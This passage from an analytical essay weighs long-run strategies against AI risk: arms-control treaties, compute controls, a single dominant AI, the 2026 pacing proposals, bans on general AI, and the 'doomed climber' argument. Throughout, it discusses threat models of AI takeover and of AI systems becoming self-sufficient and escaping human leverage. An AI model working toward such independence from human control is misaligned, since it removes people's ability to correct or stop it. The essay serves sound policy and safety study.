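A binding agreement is the most familiar way to stop a race. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose two rivals earn 3 points a year each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each values next year's points at 90% of this year's, and both race for ever once either discovers that the other has cheated. Holding back is then better if a cheat can expect to be discovered within six years, but cheating is better if discovery takes seven.

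Such an agreement therefore depends on inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades. Even good inspection would fail if a single breach gave the cheating side a permanent lead, because the other side would have no later chance to respond. Over 500 years, the agreement would also have to survive wars and revolutions and bind countries that do not yet exist.

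One advantage of military agreements is that every state would like its enemies to be slower. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep human control over their weapons. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. An AI that followed its instructions exactly might have reported an attack.

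Governments could also enforce limits by controlling the chips and data centres that AIs run on. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, this would keep AIs dependent on people and so preserve people's leverage over them. The limits would have to survive every improvement in hardware, including any that let a dangerous AI run on a few ordinary computers. They would also give great power to whoever controlled the computing, and those people's aims would have to be aligned instead of the machines'. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would make tyranny less likely but leave more competitors, who would need to reach an agreement.

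A single dominant AI could end competition without relying on trust between rivals, but its goals would have to remain good for as long as it ruled. It would also replace a continuing risk with a large initial one. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of having fatally wrong goals and is otherwise completely safe, while continued competition carries a 0.05% risk of extinction each year. The total risk from competition would be about 5% over 100 years and 22% over 500, passing the dominant AI's 10% at about 210 years. These figures are invented, but they show how someone concerned with centuries might favour a concentration of power that others would rightly find alarming. Avoiding extinction is also not enough, because a dominant AI could do that and still serve a dictator.

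### Proposals in 2026

Current proposals are much more limited. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines a law for leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

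Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Safety advocates had criticized an earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress as weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web reported in October that, under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

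Amodei's plan addresses only the coming years. If a new generation of AI would otherwise appear every six months, delaying each one by 90 days would reduce the number of generations in 500 years from 1,000 to about 670. If each handover to a new generation carried a 1% chance of losing safety, the chance of keeping it throughout would rise from 0.004% to only 0.12%. The delay would help much more if developers used it to make each handover safer. Keeping this up for centuries would require governments to keep enforcing the rule and other countries to adopt it.

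On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The principle has no end date, but these measures are meant for the near future. To prevent gradual disempowerment, the compact would have to define control by what people can actually decide and change. Otherwise, a government could comply even if its ministers approved whatever their AIs recommended.

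## Whether not building general AI is safer in the long run

The pacing proposals of 2026 would slow the leading AI companies by months, whereas Ellen, Landry and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody should build general AI. If they are right about the danger, a ban is the obvious policy, but people would have to maintain it for as long as the danger lasts, and humanity could go extinct from other causes while the ban held.

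### How long a ban could hold

If a worldwide ban on general AI has a 1% chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. For a 99% chance of lasting 500 years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about one in 50,000, which is as demanding as the standard for the AI itself. No treaty has proved nearly that reliable. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty probably slowed the spread of these weapons, but a ban on general AI might fail if even one group built it.

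However, a ban could collapse without causing extinction, because governments could restore it before anyone built a self-sufficient AI. If only one collapse in ten led to such an AI, the chance of one being built would be 0.1% a year, and the chance of getting through 500 years without one would be 61%.

Delay also helps if researchers use the time to make the eventual AI safer. Suppose that an AI built today would have a 50% chance of causing extinction, and that the risk halves with every 50 years of research. If the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, and someone builds the AI as soon as it fails, the average risk is about 21%. On Landry's view, research cannot reduce the danger, so the same ban would give humanity an extra century on average and then the same fate. That century would matter a great deal to the people living in it, but Landry and Ellen need the ban to last for ever.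 Someone who thinks that safe AI is difficult but possible needs it to last only until researchers succeed.

### Other threats during a ban

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given how long humans have already survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that. The same calculation for the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives the likely limit of one in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

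This record could mislead, because a species that died out early would never do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest model, correcting for it less than doubles the limits. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and so would have a short past. The bias becomes severe only if science always takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

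The limits cover only dangers that are no worse now than they were for early humans. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation, such as its dependence on long supply chains (cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Humans have no comparable record of surviving the dangers from weapons and new technologies.

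Nuclear war seems unlikely to kill everyone directly. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another group predicts much less smoke. The survivors would be less able to cope with the next disaster.

Engineered pandemics are harder to assess. Ord put the risk that they cause extinction or a comparable disaster over the coming century at one in 30. Thorstad thinks that is too high, and another study called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" but did not rule it out. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh and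 Higgins think that technologies nobody has yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk.

Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, including about one in ten from unaligned AI. That leaves roughly one in 15 for all other causes. The table extends these estimates over 500 years by assuming the rates stay constant.

| Event | Yearly rate | Chance within 500 years |
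|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, almost certain upper limit | 1 in 14,000 | 3.5% |
| Natural extinction, likely upper limit | 1 in 870,000 | 0.06% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pandemics (Ord) | about 1 in 3,000 | 16% |
| Catastrophe from all causes except AI (Ord) | about 1 in 1,400 | 29% |
| Collapse of a ban on general AI | 1 in 100 (assumed) | 99.3% |

Ord offers his figures only as orders of magnitude, and they include some catastrophes that people would survive. If his figures are a hundred times too high, the 29% falls to about 0.3%. Nobody can show which percentage is closer to the truth. A world without general AI therefore also fails Ellen's own test, since nobody can guarantee that its risk of extinction stays below 1% over 500 years.

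### Whether AI would reduce those threats

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the usual argument against a permanent ban, which is that it would leave people exposed to other catastrophes that safe and powerful AI could help prevent. Such AI could automate many of the preventive measures. For example, it might detect a new pathogen within days and design a vaccine against it.

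This reply assumes what is in dispute, as does Shulman's account of how the time of perils could end. Ellen writes in *The Control Problem* that nobody can rely on a researcher's claim that alignment is "possible in principle" unless reasoning from sound premises supports it. The reply therefore cannot refute Landry's argument, but it matters to anyone unsure whether the argument is right.

Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 50% and halves every 50 years, and that other catastrophes keep to Ord's rate of one in 15 a century until people build an aligned AI, which then prevents them all. Waiting makes the AI safer but prolongs exposure to the other catastrophes. The best time to build is after about 170 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 5%. If the other risks were a tenth as large, the best time would be after about 330 years, when the risk from AI would be about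 0.5%. If research never made AI safer, there would be no reason to delay building it, and people would have to choose between building at once and never building.

The post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* also finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. It warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Almost everyone alive today will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also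 warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation doesn't really answer Landry, because a gamble can be good for people alive now and still make it much less likely that anyone is alive in 500 years.

### Whether human societies are any safer

In the discussion of *Designing for perpetual control*, the reader who called humanity a perpetual learning machine argued that the main danger for a society of advanced AIs is that it will destroy itself with its own technology, and that people face the same danger. The reader said people are letting their yearly risk grow, so their history will also end in disaster eventually. Competent AIs might instead reduce the yearly risk fast enough to keep the total risk small.

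A commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* worried that Ellen's argument "proves too much", because it seems to make survival the only value that anything could hold for long. Another commenter expected selection to reshape people too. Even without more powerful technology, they thought, bizarre cultures that put reproduction above every other value would dominate human society within a few thousand generations, although people today do not want this. Ellen largely agreed, unless cultures connected over their deeper biological needs. A few thousand generations is at least 50,000 years, so this does not threaten a plan for 500 years. But it is the same process that Ellen describes in machines, and nobody intends the result in either case.

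The economist Robin Hanson expects trouble much sooner. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he predicts that the population will fall and that innovation will stop in around 50 to 100 years. He argues that the world now has far fewer distinct cultures, that they change faster, and that selection does less to weed out harmful changes. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes how Hanson treats fears of AI as part of a wider fear of changing values and of the future. Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far human values could change, so he sees no reason for people who worry about this to single out AI.

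The comparison is a strong argument against anyone who wants the future to keep today's values. It is weaker against Landry and Ellen, who ask only that people survive. Medieval Europeans would have found much of modern life repugnant, but their descendants are alive. Changing values threaten the ban itself more directly, because it would need the support of people in 2526. If Hanson is right that innovation will stop, the ban would be easier to keep for a while, but a shrinking civilisation might be less able to enforce it.

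Ellen responds to the comparison between human societies and AIs much as to Christiano's comparison with having a child, by saying that people share an organic make-up and its needs. Ellen adds that people have "skin in the game", because a group that poisons its surroundings also poisons itself, and selection then removes whatever made it do so.

This is a good answer for harms that are local or gradual. A village that ruins its well suffers first, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake. The answer fares poorly for a disaster that strikes everyone at once, because there would be no other, more careful humanity for selection to favour. Ellen acknowledges that people could destroy themselves on this scale. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are dangerous because their makers can harm the whole species before selection can act.

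People and AIs both keep modifying themselves, so Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is not by itself a reason to prefer a world without general AI. Landry and Ellen need their claim about conflicting physical needs to justify that preference.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if disaster is inevitable, trying to make AI safer could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The bystander should refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

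Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that one expects AI to have at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

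Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to the conclusion that people should not make AI safer. Almost everyone will want to reject this conclusion.

Suppose, for example, that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and that the number doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. After 20 years, a failure would kill everyone. If the chance of failure is 20% a year, there is only about a 1% chance that AI will reach that point without an earlier failure. If safety work cuts the yearly chance to 5%, that chance rises to 36%, so the first failure is much more likely to be one that kills everyone.

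Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to avoid the conclusion. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The reply is that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it requires precision while harm does not. Even if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, chance will sometimes give attack the advantage, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do. This reply assumes that such lapses in safety do not become rare fast enough to keep the total risk low.

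Others would accept that failure is coming and try to limit the damage, as a safety net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that harm is harder to undo than to prevent. They concede that some measures help with both prevention and limiting damage. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth providing.

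The remaining way out, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to look beyond the first failure. People might learn from it, the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster, or the disaster might be coming anyway, in which case it makes sense to save lives before it arrives. To the point about learning, they reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This leaves out the possibility that a bad enough fall would end all climbing, which they mention in a note and call somewhat naive, though they admit they have no decisive argument against it.

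In the example above, if governments halted the growth of AI's power after ten years, no failure could kill more than about 10 million people, and safety work would simply make failures rarer. The third premise applies to safety measures that encourage developers to build more powerful AI, and a limit on power does the opposite. Anyone who finds the other premises convincing therefore has more reason to support such a limit than to abandon safety work. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow.

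### Limits short of a permanent ban

Aguirre would limit AI in this way while keeping most of its benefits. He defines general AI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. "Tool AI" would not have all three. A system might be brilliant at designing drugs but do nothing else, or have broad knowledge but act only under close human supervision. He proposes that the law and the chips themselves enforce hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm.

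Not building general AI would prevent a single AI from taking over the economy, but it might not prevent AI tools from becoming self-sufficient together. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems. If separate tools together ran the mines, chip factories and power stations without human workers, Landry's argument would apply even though no single tool was general. A rule that kept people in essential jobs would address this danger more directly than a cap on intelligence.

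*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that humanity needs the ability to restrict AI development and, ideally, to verify that everyone complies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives a detailed plan for doing so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any new training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the 2025 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Only monitored sites could hold more than 16 of 2025's leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

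Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Within decades, ordinary computers would be enough. A lasting halt therefore has to suppress knowledge as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that countries outside the agreement, or secret projects in countries that joined it, could still defeat the halt. They also meant the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of that research at the leading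 companies.

| Position | General AI later? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Landry and Ellen | No | None that they think anyone can meet |
| Aguirre | Possibly | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern it, then a deliberate choice by humanity as a whole |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, perhaps after decades | Conditions might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
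| Bostrom | Yes, soon | In many of his models, a brief pause before full deployment |

A temporary halt is much easier to sustain than a permanent one. A halt with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They do not want to rely on AI to solve alignment quickly, because an early general AI might be unable to solve it or too poorly aligned to be trusted with it.

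Their conditions for ending the halt are better suited to preventing an early takeover by AI than to ensuring safety over centuries. Researchers could not learn from a few years of successful work whether small errors would shrink or grow over hundreds of successor AIs, or whether a factory's waste would prove lethal after 50 years. If governments lifted the halt on that evidence, they could still require people to run the chip factories and power stations, so that the AI would depend on human survival while governments gathered more evidence.
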